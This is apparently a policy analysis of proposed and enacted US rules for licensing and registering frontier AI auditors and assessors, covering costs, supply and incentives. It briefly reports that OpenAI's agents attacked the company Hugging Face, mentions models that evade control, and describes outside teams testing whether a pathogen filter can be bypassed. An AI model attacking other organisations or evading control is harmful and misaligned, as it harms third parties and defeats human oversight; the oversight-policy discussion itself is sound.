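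| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Compliance audit every year | The same audit, plus ongoing assessment with a report at least every six months |
| Who may do it | Any third party with "demonstrated competence" | For the assessment, only a licensed IVO |

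Each large developer would have to publish a frontier AI framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor would check whether the developer has followed that plan. The IVO would have the harder job of judging whether the plan, the developer's governance and its safeguards are good enough.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons, commit attacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether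 its safeguards are acceptable, because they would have to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic.

The auditor's "demonstrated competence" includes experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. No agency would check this before the audit, so the developer would in effect decide whether the auditor is competent. The auditor and developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. An accounting firm with a few specialists on contract could probably qualify, which should keep auditors plentiful and fees moderate. However, a developer could choose a lenient auditor, and the auditor would have no licence that could be revoked for leniency.

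The bill would require a licence only for producing the report that the government relies on, not for testing models. The case for a licence is strongest for that report. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses a third party to assess whether a model will exceed the developer's risk thresholds, but that third party would not need a licence. An organisation such as METR could therefore go on running dangerous-capability evaluations as it does now.

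An IVO might also do little testing of its own. The bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and leaves the Under Secretary to set the minimum requirements. If those requirements mostly concern documents, a licensed assessment could resemble a compliance audit, though the assessor would have a harder question to answer.

### Getting a licence

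The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would have to submit a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer's safeguards
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models and developers change
- any subcontractors it would use
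- the technical qualifications of its own assessors and of those subcontractors

The bill does not require individual assessors to pass an exam or hold a licence. Staff qualifications count towards the IVO's application. A lead partner must sign each report and certify that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts. Assessors could change employers without transferring a licence, but an IVO that lost its best people might no longer match the plan on which it was licensed.

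Before issuing a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The bill does not define independence. Nearly everyone in the field could pass a test that only barred developers from owning shares in the applicant, but few could pass one that also ruled out dependence on developers' fees. Under the stricter test, an IVO that passed would stop qualifying once most of its income came from the companies it assessed. A definition between these two might include rules about past employment, shares that staff hold in developers, and donors who made their money from AI.

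The Under Secretary must also find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses have acceptable safeguards. No assessor can ensure this, because assessors can only recommend corrections. An Under Secretary who read the requirement strictly could therefore refuse every applicant. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise on whom to license.

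An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. The subcontractor does not need a licence but must meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the IVO stays responsible for the whole report. Subcontracting helps because few organisations employ both a virologist and someone skilled in elicitation. However, specialists who work mainly for AI developers would still be excluded if the conflict rules treat that work as disqualifying.

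The bill sets no deadline for the first licence. Very large developers would have to retain an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one with capacity to take on work. If that licence were issued six months after the rules came out, the duty would begin about two years after enactment.

This timing avoids a duty that nobody could lawfully meet, but a single licensed IVO with room for one client would still start the one-year period for every very large developer. If no other organisation qualified during that year, the remaining developers would be breaking the law, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The only IVO could then charge almost any annual fee below that.

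### Access and payment

A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. By comparison, a developer could stop an ordinary compliance auditor from taking notes or removing documents.

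These rights would deal with one of the main causes of weak evaluations, since outside evaluators often get only a few days with a model and see little of its internals. But the clause on IVOs' access doesn't mention model weights or versions without safeguards, so an IVO and a developer could disagree over whether "systems" includes them. The right also begins only when a developer hires the IVO, so a licensed organisation without a client would have no more access than anyone else.

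The bill's IVO section has no rules on fees. The developer "shall retain" an IVO, so it would presumably choose and pay one. The bill bans fees that depend on the result for audits but not for IVOs, although the Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules could add that ban. The bill also doesn't include random assignment or a shared fund, both of which Anthropic suggested in its June framework. A developer could replace a critical IVO with a friendlier one at the end of a contract.

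Other provisions would make it harder for the developer to influence the findings. The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

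The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs. It would count the licensed organisations, judge whether they can meet demand, examine their independence from the industry and identify barriers to entry. The first report would be due a year after enactment, when the licensing rules might be only six months old. The bill doesn't require the office to measure fees or the accuracy of assessments, so Congress would learn much more about supply than about price or quality.

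### Losing a licence when a model turns out to be unsafe

The Under Secretary's rules would have to require revocation on at least these six findings:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk, unless the IVO had warned of the problem.
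- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- The IVO has failed to comply with its duties under the verification section of the act.

The clause on failed models is the most unusual because an IVO could lose its licence without having broken any rule. Inadequate safeguards would be enough to trigger the clause, even if nobody was harmed. To keep its licence, the IVO would have to prove that it had identified the relevant failure in a report and recommended adequate corrections. It would also have to prove that the failure arose because the developer did not make those corrections, and not from any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

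This clause gives an IVO a reason to work hard and be candid, which an exam cannot test. Suppose that one model in five has a serious flaw in its safeguards each year, and that routine work finds 50% of these flaws while careful work finds 80%. Suppose also that half of the flaws an IVO misses later come to light. An IVO that does routine work then has a 5% chance per client of losing its licence each year (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). Careful work lowers that to 2% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5). If the licence is worth $10 million in future profits, careful work saves the IVO an expected $300,000 per client per year, so it would pay up to that much for the extra care.

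The incentive to work carefully depends on the chance that someone discovers a missed flaw. If one missed flaw in twenty came to light instead of one in two, careful work would save the IVO only $30,000. Catastrophes are too rare to expose many missed flaws, but the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings. Having a second IVO repeat a sample of the work would make the threat of revocation more credible, if enough IVOs existed to do it.

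The clause may put off some of the organisations whose skills the field most needs. On the same numbers, a careful IVO with five clients would have almost a 10% chance of losing its licence in a year, and about a 40% chance over five years, if the failures were independent. A large accounting firm could survive that because it has other income, but a specialised non-profit might have to close.

Revocation would also affect developers, because the bill gives them no set period to replace an IVO that loses its licence. With only a few IVOs in the market, the Under Secretary might avoid finding that models had failed, because that finding would make revocation compulsory.

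An IVO could protect itself by warning about everything. A report that lists 80 weaknesses is likely to include the one that matters, but the Under Secretary might not notice it among the other 79. The requirement to recommend adequate corrections limits this somewhat, since a vague warning would not be enough. The developer's power to hire someone else also limits it somewhat, but discourages justified warnings too.

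As worded, the clause could even penalise an IVO for reporting its own mistake. Suppose an IVO discovers in October that it missed a flaw in April. It reports the mistake within seven days, as the bill requires, and the developer fixes the flaw at once. The model had still "failed to achieve" acceptable mitigation since April, because of the IVO's mistake rather than the developer's inaction. Read literally, the clause would take away the IVO's licence even though it had corrected its error. The Under Secretary's rules would need to prevent this, perhaps by treating prompt correction as a defence.

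Under a milder rule, an IVO would lose its licence only if it had failed to take reasonable care. That would be fairer to careful teams that had bad luck and would make entering the market less risky. But inspectors would need to know what reasonable care looks like, and evaluators have not yet agreed on good practice. Judging IVOs by results partly avoids this problem, but it also punishes some that did nothing wrong.

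The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. Victims could still sue for death or serious physical injury, but only if they could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the act and the official guidance could not be found to have committed such misconduct.

Without this immunity, a single lawsuit could cost an IVO many times what it is worth, and few insurers would accept the risk. The immunity should therefore increase the supply of IVOs and lower their fees. It would also remove a possible check on quality, because an insurer that had to pay claims would want to examine an IVO's methods and would charge careless IVOs more.

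An IVO might still want insurance against losing its licence. An insurer would have no past revocations to base a premium on, and a generous policy would weaken the IVO's incentive to be careful. Subcontractors might have a harder time, because the bill makes them "stand in the place of" the IVO but gives the immunity to licensed IVOs. A small biology laboratory working as a subcontractor could not be sure it was protected.

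### Would there be enough assessors?

An estimate of capacity has to start with the number of very large developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that would face audits under the June draft of the bill. Adding Meta gives a low figure of five. A high figure of ten would include companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, along with some large Chinese developers. All of these have enough revenue, but it is less certain that each has trained a model above the computing threshold and spent $10 billion on AI development.

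The number of assessors needed for each developer is harder to estimate. An IVO would have to cover biology, cyber security, loss of control and governance, watch for changes between reports, and examine how the developer uses its models internally. The estimate below assumes 10 to 40 full-time assessors per developer. For comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models from several developers and do research.

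The supply figures are guesses based on the small size of the field. They rest on the assumptions that 100 to 200 skilled people outside developers and governments would be willing to work on these assessments, and that the independence requirement would exclude 20% to 60% of them. A rule against owning shares in a developer might exclude about 20%, while a rule that also excludes people whose employers get much of their income from developers might exclude about 60%.

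| | Least shortage | Middle case | Greatest shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large developers | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Assessors per developer | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| **Assessors needed** | **50** | **140** | **400** |
| Skilled people willing to do the work | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| Share excluded as not independent | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| **Assessors available** | **160** | **90** | **40** |
| Assessors needed with automated evaluation | 26 | 88 | 320 |

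Before automation, the supply ranges from one-tenth to about three times what the developers need. Both extremes are unlikely, since each requires every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. In the middle case, IVOs could fill about two-thirds of the posts.

Team size affects the shortage at least as much as the independence rule does. In the case with the greatest shortage, halving the share of people excluded would raise the supply from 40 people to 70, while halving the size of each team would reduce the need from 400 to 200. The Under Secretary would therefore influence the shortage through both the minimum requirements for an assessment and the test of independence.

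Automated evaluation could reduce the need for staff. AI systems can run tests, try many prompts, score answers and search long records of a model's behaviour. If they speed up a share *a* of the work by a factor *s*, then:

staff needed = original staff × (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*)

The middle case assumes that half the work becomes four times as fast. The number of people needed then falls to 62.5% of its original level, or about 88, just below the 90 available. The case with the least shortage assumes that 60% of the work becomes five times as fast. The case with the greatest shortage assumes that 30% becomes three times as fast, which would still leave IVOs 280 people short.

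People would still have to interview the developer's staff, decide whether safeguards are adequate and sign the report, so a team would need enough people for those tasks however fast the automated part became. Automated evaluation may also lead to more testing instead of fewer staff, which would raise quality but not ease the shortage.

The need for assessors could also grow. In the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) said that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If this added 30% to the work in the middle case, IVOs would need about 114 people even with automation, and would again have too few.

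Automation also raises a problem of independence. The best systems for testing a frontier model are likely to be other frontier models, which come from the companies under assessment. An IVO that used one developer's model to test another's would rely on the industry it is supposed to be independent of. If every IVO used the same model, they might all miss the same flaws, and a second assessment would add little.

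In the middle case without automation, supply falls 36% short of need. With the elasticities from the earlier price example (0.5 for supply and 0.1 for demand), fees would rise by roughly 60%. If each assessor costs $1 million a year, including computing and overheads, a team of 20 would cost $32 million a year instead of $20 million. The $32 million is about 1% of the $3.3 billion a year that a developer at the top threshold spends on AI development.

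Very large developers could easily afford this. Organisations that compete for the same staff with much less money would struggle, such as universities, governments and non-profits that test models without a licence. A well-paid market in licensed assessments could therefore reduce unlicensed evaluation, even though the bill permits it.

### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. According to *A View from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the draft would have required licensed IVOs to audit large developers twice a year and would have shielded the IVOs from liability. The July bill keeps the shield and the minimum of one audit every six months, but only very large developers would need a licensed IVO. Scarce licensed staff would therefore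 not have to audit smaller companies.

The treatment of state laws also changed. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), the June draft would have overridden state laws that regulate AI models, under a provision that expired after three years. Tech Times reported that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The July bill's provision is narrower, covering transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reports, but it has no expiry date.

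Because the bill doesn't delay this provision until the federal system is ready, states could lose the power to impose new audit duties on developers about two years before a licensed IVO had to begin work. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of mostly favourable comments released by Lori Trahan's office, AVERI asked for state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. It also wanted clearer auditing provisions, but called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far.

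### Supporters and critics

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted the IVO model around the country, praised the bill for licensing competing organisations, letting them improve their methods, and revoking the licences of those whose work "does not hold up in the field". It also asked for more government powers to make developers close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom was endorsing its own idea, but its argument is a partial answer to Friedman's objection that licences freeze old methods, because the bill sets the result that safeguards must achieve and leaves each IVO to propose how to test for it.

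King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also welcomed this flexibility. But the licensing office would have to compare plans that use different tests and may not produce comparable results. A single approved method would be easier to inspect, but also easier for developers to prepare for.

*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects to the Act's override of state laws and to its lack of a route for whistleblowers to report violations. Whistleblowing bears directly on the quality of assessments, because a developer's employees may know that it misled its IVO, and so may the IVO's own staff. A safe way to report this would make poor work more likely to be detected and so strengthen the threat to revoke a licence.

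ARI (2026) proposed its own federal system in August, in which the government would hold developers' frameworks to minimum standards and independent assessors would verify compliance. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks. The more precisely the government defines an adequate framework, the less each IVO has to decide, and the easier it is to recruit competent assessors and check their work.

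The IVO's regular assessments would take place whether or not anything had gone wrong. A contributor to Accounting Today overlooked this in complaining that the bill responds to problems only after someone discovers them. The contributor also complained that the bill does not require a record of each decision when a developer makes it, which is a good point. An assessor who arrives in June cannot easily reconstruct why a developer released a model in February if nobody wrote the reasons down.

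*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses the licensing office. The bill has the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary and gives that official a long list of duties, but no staff or budget. Large developers would pay a registration fee, but it would cover only the cost of registering them. An office with few staff could issue licences slowly, restricting the supply of assessors, or approve plans without much scrutiny, making the licence a weak sign of quality.

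A government agency could instead do the assessments itself. Developers would no longer choose and pay their assessors, and staff with security clearances could examine the most sensitive risks. But the agency would have to recruit many of the same people the IVOs would hire, probably at lower salaries. It would also depend on annual budgets and on the administration in office.

Anthropic appears to have moved away from licensing. Its June framework recommended exploring a licence, but a later draft bill attributed to the company contains none, according to comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill ever introduced, criticised the omission. He argued that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer developers the least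 troublesome audit at the lowest price.

Bullock is right about the incentive, but a licence alone would not remove it, because licensed IVOs would also compete for clients and developers would still choose among them. The FRONTIER Act relies on the threat of revocation to outweigh an IVO's wish to please its client. That will work only if the Under Secretary repeats enough assessments to find the lenient IVOs and has enough others to replace them. Bullock also credited Anthropic's draft with better rules on access to information, which may affect the quality of an assessment as much as the assessor's credentials do.

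### The bill in December 2026

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August one of the bill's sponsors, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for the committee to consider amendments in September. He also wanted new language on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote on a combined package was possible in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

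The November elections then gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is likely to become chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may continue without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

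On 4 December the Associated Press listed continuous independent evaluation of frontier models among the leading proposals in Congress, but found no consensus on what a final law would contain. President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). If Trahan's additions pass, assessors will also need to understand automated AI research. Most people with experience in that field work for the developers, so a strict independence test would exclude many of them.

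## California and Illinois: a register of auditors, and a duty to be audited

While Congress debated a federal licence, California and Illinois enacted their own rules, which the FRONTIER Act could displace if it passes. California will make some auditors register and will offer an optional designation to the more expert ones, but developers don't have to hire either kind. Illinois requires the largest developers to be audited every year and leaves them to find a competent auditor.

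| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A register of auditors | Designation as an IVO | A yearly audit of large frontier developers |
| Key date | 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | No | No | Yes |
| May others do the work? | No, if it is a "covered AI audit" | Yes | Yes, if they are competent and independent |
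| Does the state check skill first? | No | Yes | No |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California bills on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reported that he also urged the federal government to regulate AI, and that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally.

### Registering as an auditor in California

From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency (GovOps). The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires an auditor to pay an annual fee and provide:

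- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods

The business must register, but its individual staff don't need to. The auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure. GovOps then issues a registration number, which the auditor must show in its advertising. GovOps also publishes the information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

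None of this tests an auditor's skill. An auditor with no certifications lists none, and the act doesn't tell GovOps to reject an applicant whose procedure is poor. After registering, the auditor must follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and must choose a team that together has the knowledge the audit needs. GovOps would usually find out that a team lacked this knowledge only if someone complained.

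GovOps may adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence. It might use this power to require an exam or a minimum amount of experience, which would make the register much more like a full licence without another vote in the legislature.

### Is a dangerous-capability evaluation a covered audit?

AB 1405 defines a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, procedures or systems that a company has put in place for its AI and needs in order to comply with "state law". A test of whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus examines the model itself, so it almost certainly falls outside the definition. METR and Apollo Research could continue to run such tests without registering, and the register would do little to improve those tests.

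California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Testing is therefore one of the processes a developer needs in order to comply, so a check on whether it carried out the tests it had promised would be in scope.

Tests of safeguards are harder to classify. Suppose a developer's plan promises a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens, and an outside team tries to get past it. The filter is a system implemented for the model, and the developer has a legal duty to keep its promise. The test looks like a covered audit if the client wants to know whether the developer is complying, but probably isn't one if the client only wants to find weaknesses before release, even though the team might do the same work in both cases.

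The 2025 versions of the bill covered only audits that a state statute required. California had no such requirement for frontier developers, so few or none of their auditors would have needed to join the register. Amendments in August 2026 extended the bill to voluntary audits of compliance.

The new wording bans any unregistered "person" from conducting a covered audit, but the register is for "AI auditors", who by definition work on behalf of a third party. Under a literal reading, a developer's own compliance team would need a registration it could not get, as would a watchdog group that checked a developer's controls on its own initiative. The legislature probably did not intend this, and GovOps could clarify it by regulation. Unless it does, a cautious watchdog might avoid such work, leaving developers with less unpaid scrutiny.

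### Independence and complaints

A registered auditor must refuse an audit if it has an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest. The auditor cannot review its own earlier work for the client, and nobody on the team may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. The auditor cannot assign anyone to the audit who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

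The 2025 versions went further, banning an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit and from auditing any client that had employed it in the 12 months before. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) described these bans as a way to prevent collusion. The August 2026 amendments removed the ban on later jobs and kept only the narrower limit on former employees.

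Removing that ban should increase the supply of auditors, because many people with the right skills may want to work for a frontier developer later. The remaining limit has little effect on supply, since someone who has just left OpenAI's safety team could not audit that team's work for a year but could audit Anthropic straight away. However, the change may harm quality, because an auditor can now write a lenient report and apply for a job with the client immediately afterwards.

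The amendments improved the audit report, which must now describe anything within the scope of the audit that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in access or evidence. Staufer and colleagues found that the evaluation reports they scored seldom gave such details. But an AB 1405 report goes to the client, and the act does not require anyone to publish it.

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the GovOps website. GovOps may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, it must give them notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The act sets no fines. It also sets no schedule of inspections, so removal depends mainly on complaints.

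Few outsiders will see an audit report, so most complaints will have to come from clients or the auditor's own staff. Clients have more reason to complain about a harsh audit than a lenient one, so complaints about lenient audits will mostly have to come from staff, whom the act protects from retaliation. A coalition including the trade association TechNet told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that existing whistleblower laws already provided this protection. Even if that is right, those laws did not specifically assign any agency to collect complaints about AI auditors.

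### The exemption for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register like other auditors, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow California's accountancy law and their profession's code of conduct and auditing standards. If GovOps decides that an accountant has broken the act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses the state's accountants and would investigate.

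In 2025 the board criticised the bill because it expected inconsistency over who could perform audits, overlapping regulation and extra costs, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The exemption, added in the August 2026 amendments, addresses much of this criticism. The Senate's list of opponents dated 25 August does not include the board, though CalMatters still shows it as opposed.

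The exemption should bring more firms into the market and lower the price of routine audits, because accountants won't have to learn a second set of rules and document their compliance. It also favours accountants over small specialist firms, which must meet AB 1405's rules directly.

Its effect on quality depends on the work. An accountant may be better than an AI researcher at checking whether the right managers approved a release, but may be unable to judge a pathogen filter. The professional code requires accountants to be competent for the work they accept, so a responsible firm would hire a specialist to judge the filter. GovOps would not check in advance that the firm had done so.

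### What the register could cost

GovOps estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations. The money would cover the website, staff, complaints and coordination of enforcement. The estimate equals 50% to 100% of the annual budget of the federal centre that tests frontier models, though the register would do no testing.

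Legislative analyses in August 2026 repeated the estimate even though the bill had changed considerably. GovOps would now have to issue registration numbers and decide on removals, but it would leave investigations of accountants to their board.

AB 1405 limits fees to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees had to cover the whole estimated cost, 50 auditors would each pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, while 500 would each pay $10,000 to $20,000. With 50 auditors, a specialist team that did two audits a year would have to add $50,000 to $100,000 to the price of each audit to recover its fee.

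The register covers auditors of every kind of AI system, so it could eventually have hundreds of members. But without an audit requirement in California, few firms may find it worthwhile to register in 2029. Low membership would keep fees high, which could in turn deter firms from registering. GovOps could avoid this by charging small firms less or by using the state's general fund, which is listed in its estimate as one source of funding.

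A public list might also lower prices. The civil liberties group Oakland Privacy supported the bill partly because a business that had never bought an audit could use the register to compare auditors. Customers could more easily find an alternative to an expensive firm, but they would find it harder to judge quality if they mistook registration for official approval.

### SB 813's optional designation

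California's other new law, SB 813, does require a check of applicants' skill. By 1 January 2028, GovOps must publish criteria for designating organisations as IVOs. An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. GovOps must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result.

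The definition fits dangerous-capability evaluators better than AB 1405's does, because it concerns the risks posed by a model. It is somewhat confusing, though, because it describes an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, meaning someone who conducts compliance audits. Under another clause, an IVO does not have to conduct such audits to register, so an organisation that only tests models could probably still apply.

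The 2025 version would have given developers a strong reason to use the system. If a designated private body certified a model, courts would have presumed that the developer was not liable for harm the model caused, unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the enacted version, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, but it does not settle the case. This weaker protection reduces demand for IVOs, but it also gives developers less reason to look for a lenient one.

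By July 2026, the bill instead proposed a seven-member commission that would write two levels of safety standard, one for legal compliance and another for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that no seven people could have enough expertise in health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also objected that the bill left unclear whether the standards would go through the state's normal rule-making process. TechNet warned of conflicting state systems, citing similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut.

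The legislature dropped the commission and both levels of standard. GovOps will instead consult working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more expertise, but it also lets developers help write the criteria for the organisations that will assess them. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to shape the criteria for its own benefit, though it does not help if all of them prefer lenient assessors.

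Dropping the commission also made designation easier to obtain. Under the July version, an IVO would have been judged on whether it could verify that a system "will maintain" an appropriate level of risk, which nobody can promise. The final criteria concern the ability to assess risks and choose suitable measurements, so more organisations could honestly claim to meet them.

SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Designation therefore works like the certification that Friedman preferred to licensing, except that it applies to organisations. It should not reduce the supply of evaluations or raise their price much, but a developer that doesn't want a careful assessment can hire an evaluator that isn't designated.

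### Objections to building the register first

AB 1405 neither required audits nor prescribed how to conduct them, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) pointed out. The Chamber of Commerce and another trade group, TechCA, were therefore wrong when they criticized the bill in 2025 for imposing mandatory audits before standards and qualified auditors existed.

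But the trade groups had reason to expect a register to make mandatory audits more likely. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, argued in 2026 that a general framework for auditors could commit the state to a solution before it had identified the problem. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who welcomed the new laws, told CIO Dive that they were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits.

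An earlier version of California's 2025 frontier AI law would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but the legislature removed the provision before passing the law.

### Illinois requires the audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, originally SB 315, requires annual audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The requirement starts in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

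In a committee hearing in May, the Illinois Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then amended the bill to clarify who could audit. The enacted version requires "demonstrated competence", as the FRONTIER Act would for its compliance auditors. That requirement would exclude most people, but a firm that had once hired a consultant on the safety of frontier models might meet it.

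TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards or certifications. This is a fair criticism of the act's reference to "generally accepted auditing standards", since none yet exist specifically for frontier AI safety. Licensing auditors would not solve the problem unless there was first agreement on what they should do.

No Illinois agency approves auditors in advance, and the act sets no penalty for a careless one. The state can fine the developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a developer hired an obviously incompetent auditor, the Attorney General could argue that the developer had failed to obtain the audit the law requires. Developers therefore have a reason to choose auditors whose competence they can prove, but no reason to choose strict ones.

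Publication may do more for quality. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the auditor's methods, which lets other experts criticise them, and the lead auditor's signature puts their own reputation at stake. Heavy redactions would weaken this check.

The act should draw new firms into the market. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of automated hiring tools, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection largely credits that law for the existence of many AI auditing firms, including Holistic AI and Babl. This suggests that a legal duty attracts auditors, but reviewing a frontier developer takes different skills from auditing a hiring tool, so the example doesn't show that new firms would do the work well.

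Illinois will probably not need many auditors. If ten developers qualify and each audit takes six people three months, the work would require 15 full-time auditors, compared with 140 in the middle estimate for the FRONTIER Act's ongoing assessments. At $500,000 a year per auditor, each audit would cost $750,000. Because accountants could do much of the work, the price should rise less than it would for tests that require rare elicitation skills.

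The fines also loosely limit the price of an audit. A developer that cared only about money would not pay $1.5 million for its first audit if the fine for skipping it was at most $1 million. In practice, developers would also consider bad publicity and larger fines in later years.

Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of AI start-ups, called the audits an expensive requirement for companies with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts almost all such companies for now, but Kudon replied that this amount would not seem like much as the industry grew. The number of audits could therefore rise well above ten unless Illinois raises the threshold.

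### When a California firm does an Illinois audit

In 2028, a California firm can audit a developer under Illinois's audit requirement without registering anywhere, because California's register does not have to open until 2029. It is less clear whether the firm would have to register after that.

Suppose a San Francisco firm audits a San Francisco developer under the Illinois act in March 2029. AB 1405 covers audits of controls needed to comply with "state law". In a California statute, that phrase most naturally means California law, and registrants list only California laws on the registration form. On this reading, the firm does not need to register.

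However, the Illinois act largely copies California's frontier law, so the developer will probably use the same controls to comply with both. An audit of those controls for Illinois would also assess what the developer needs under California law. The wording of AB 1405 could cover that audit, even if nobody had asked the auditor about compliance in California.

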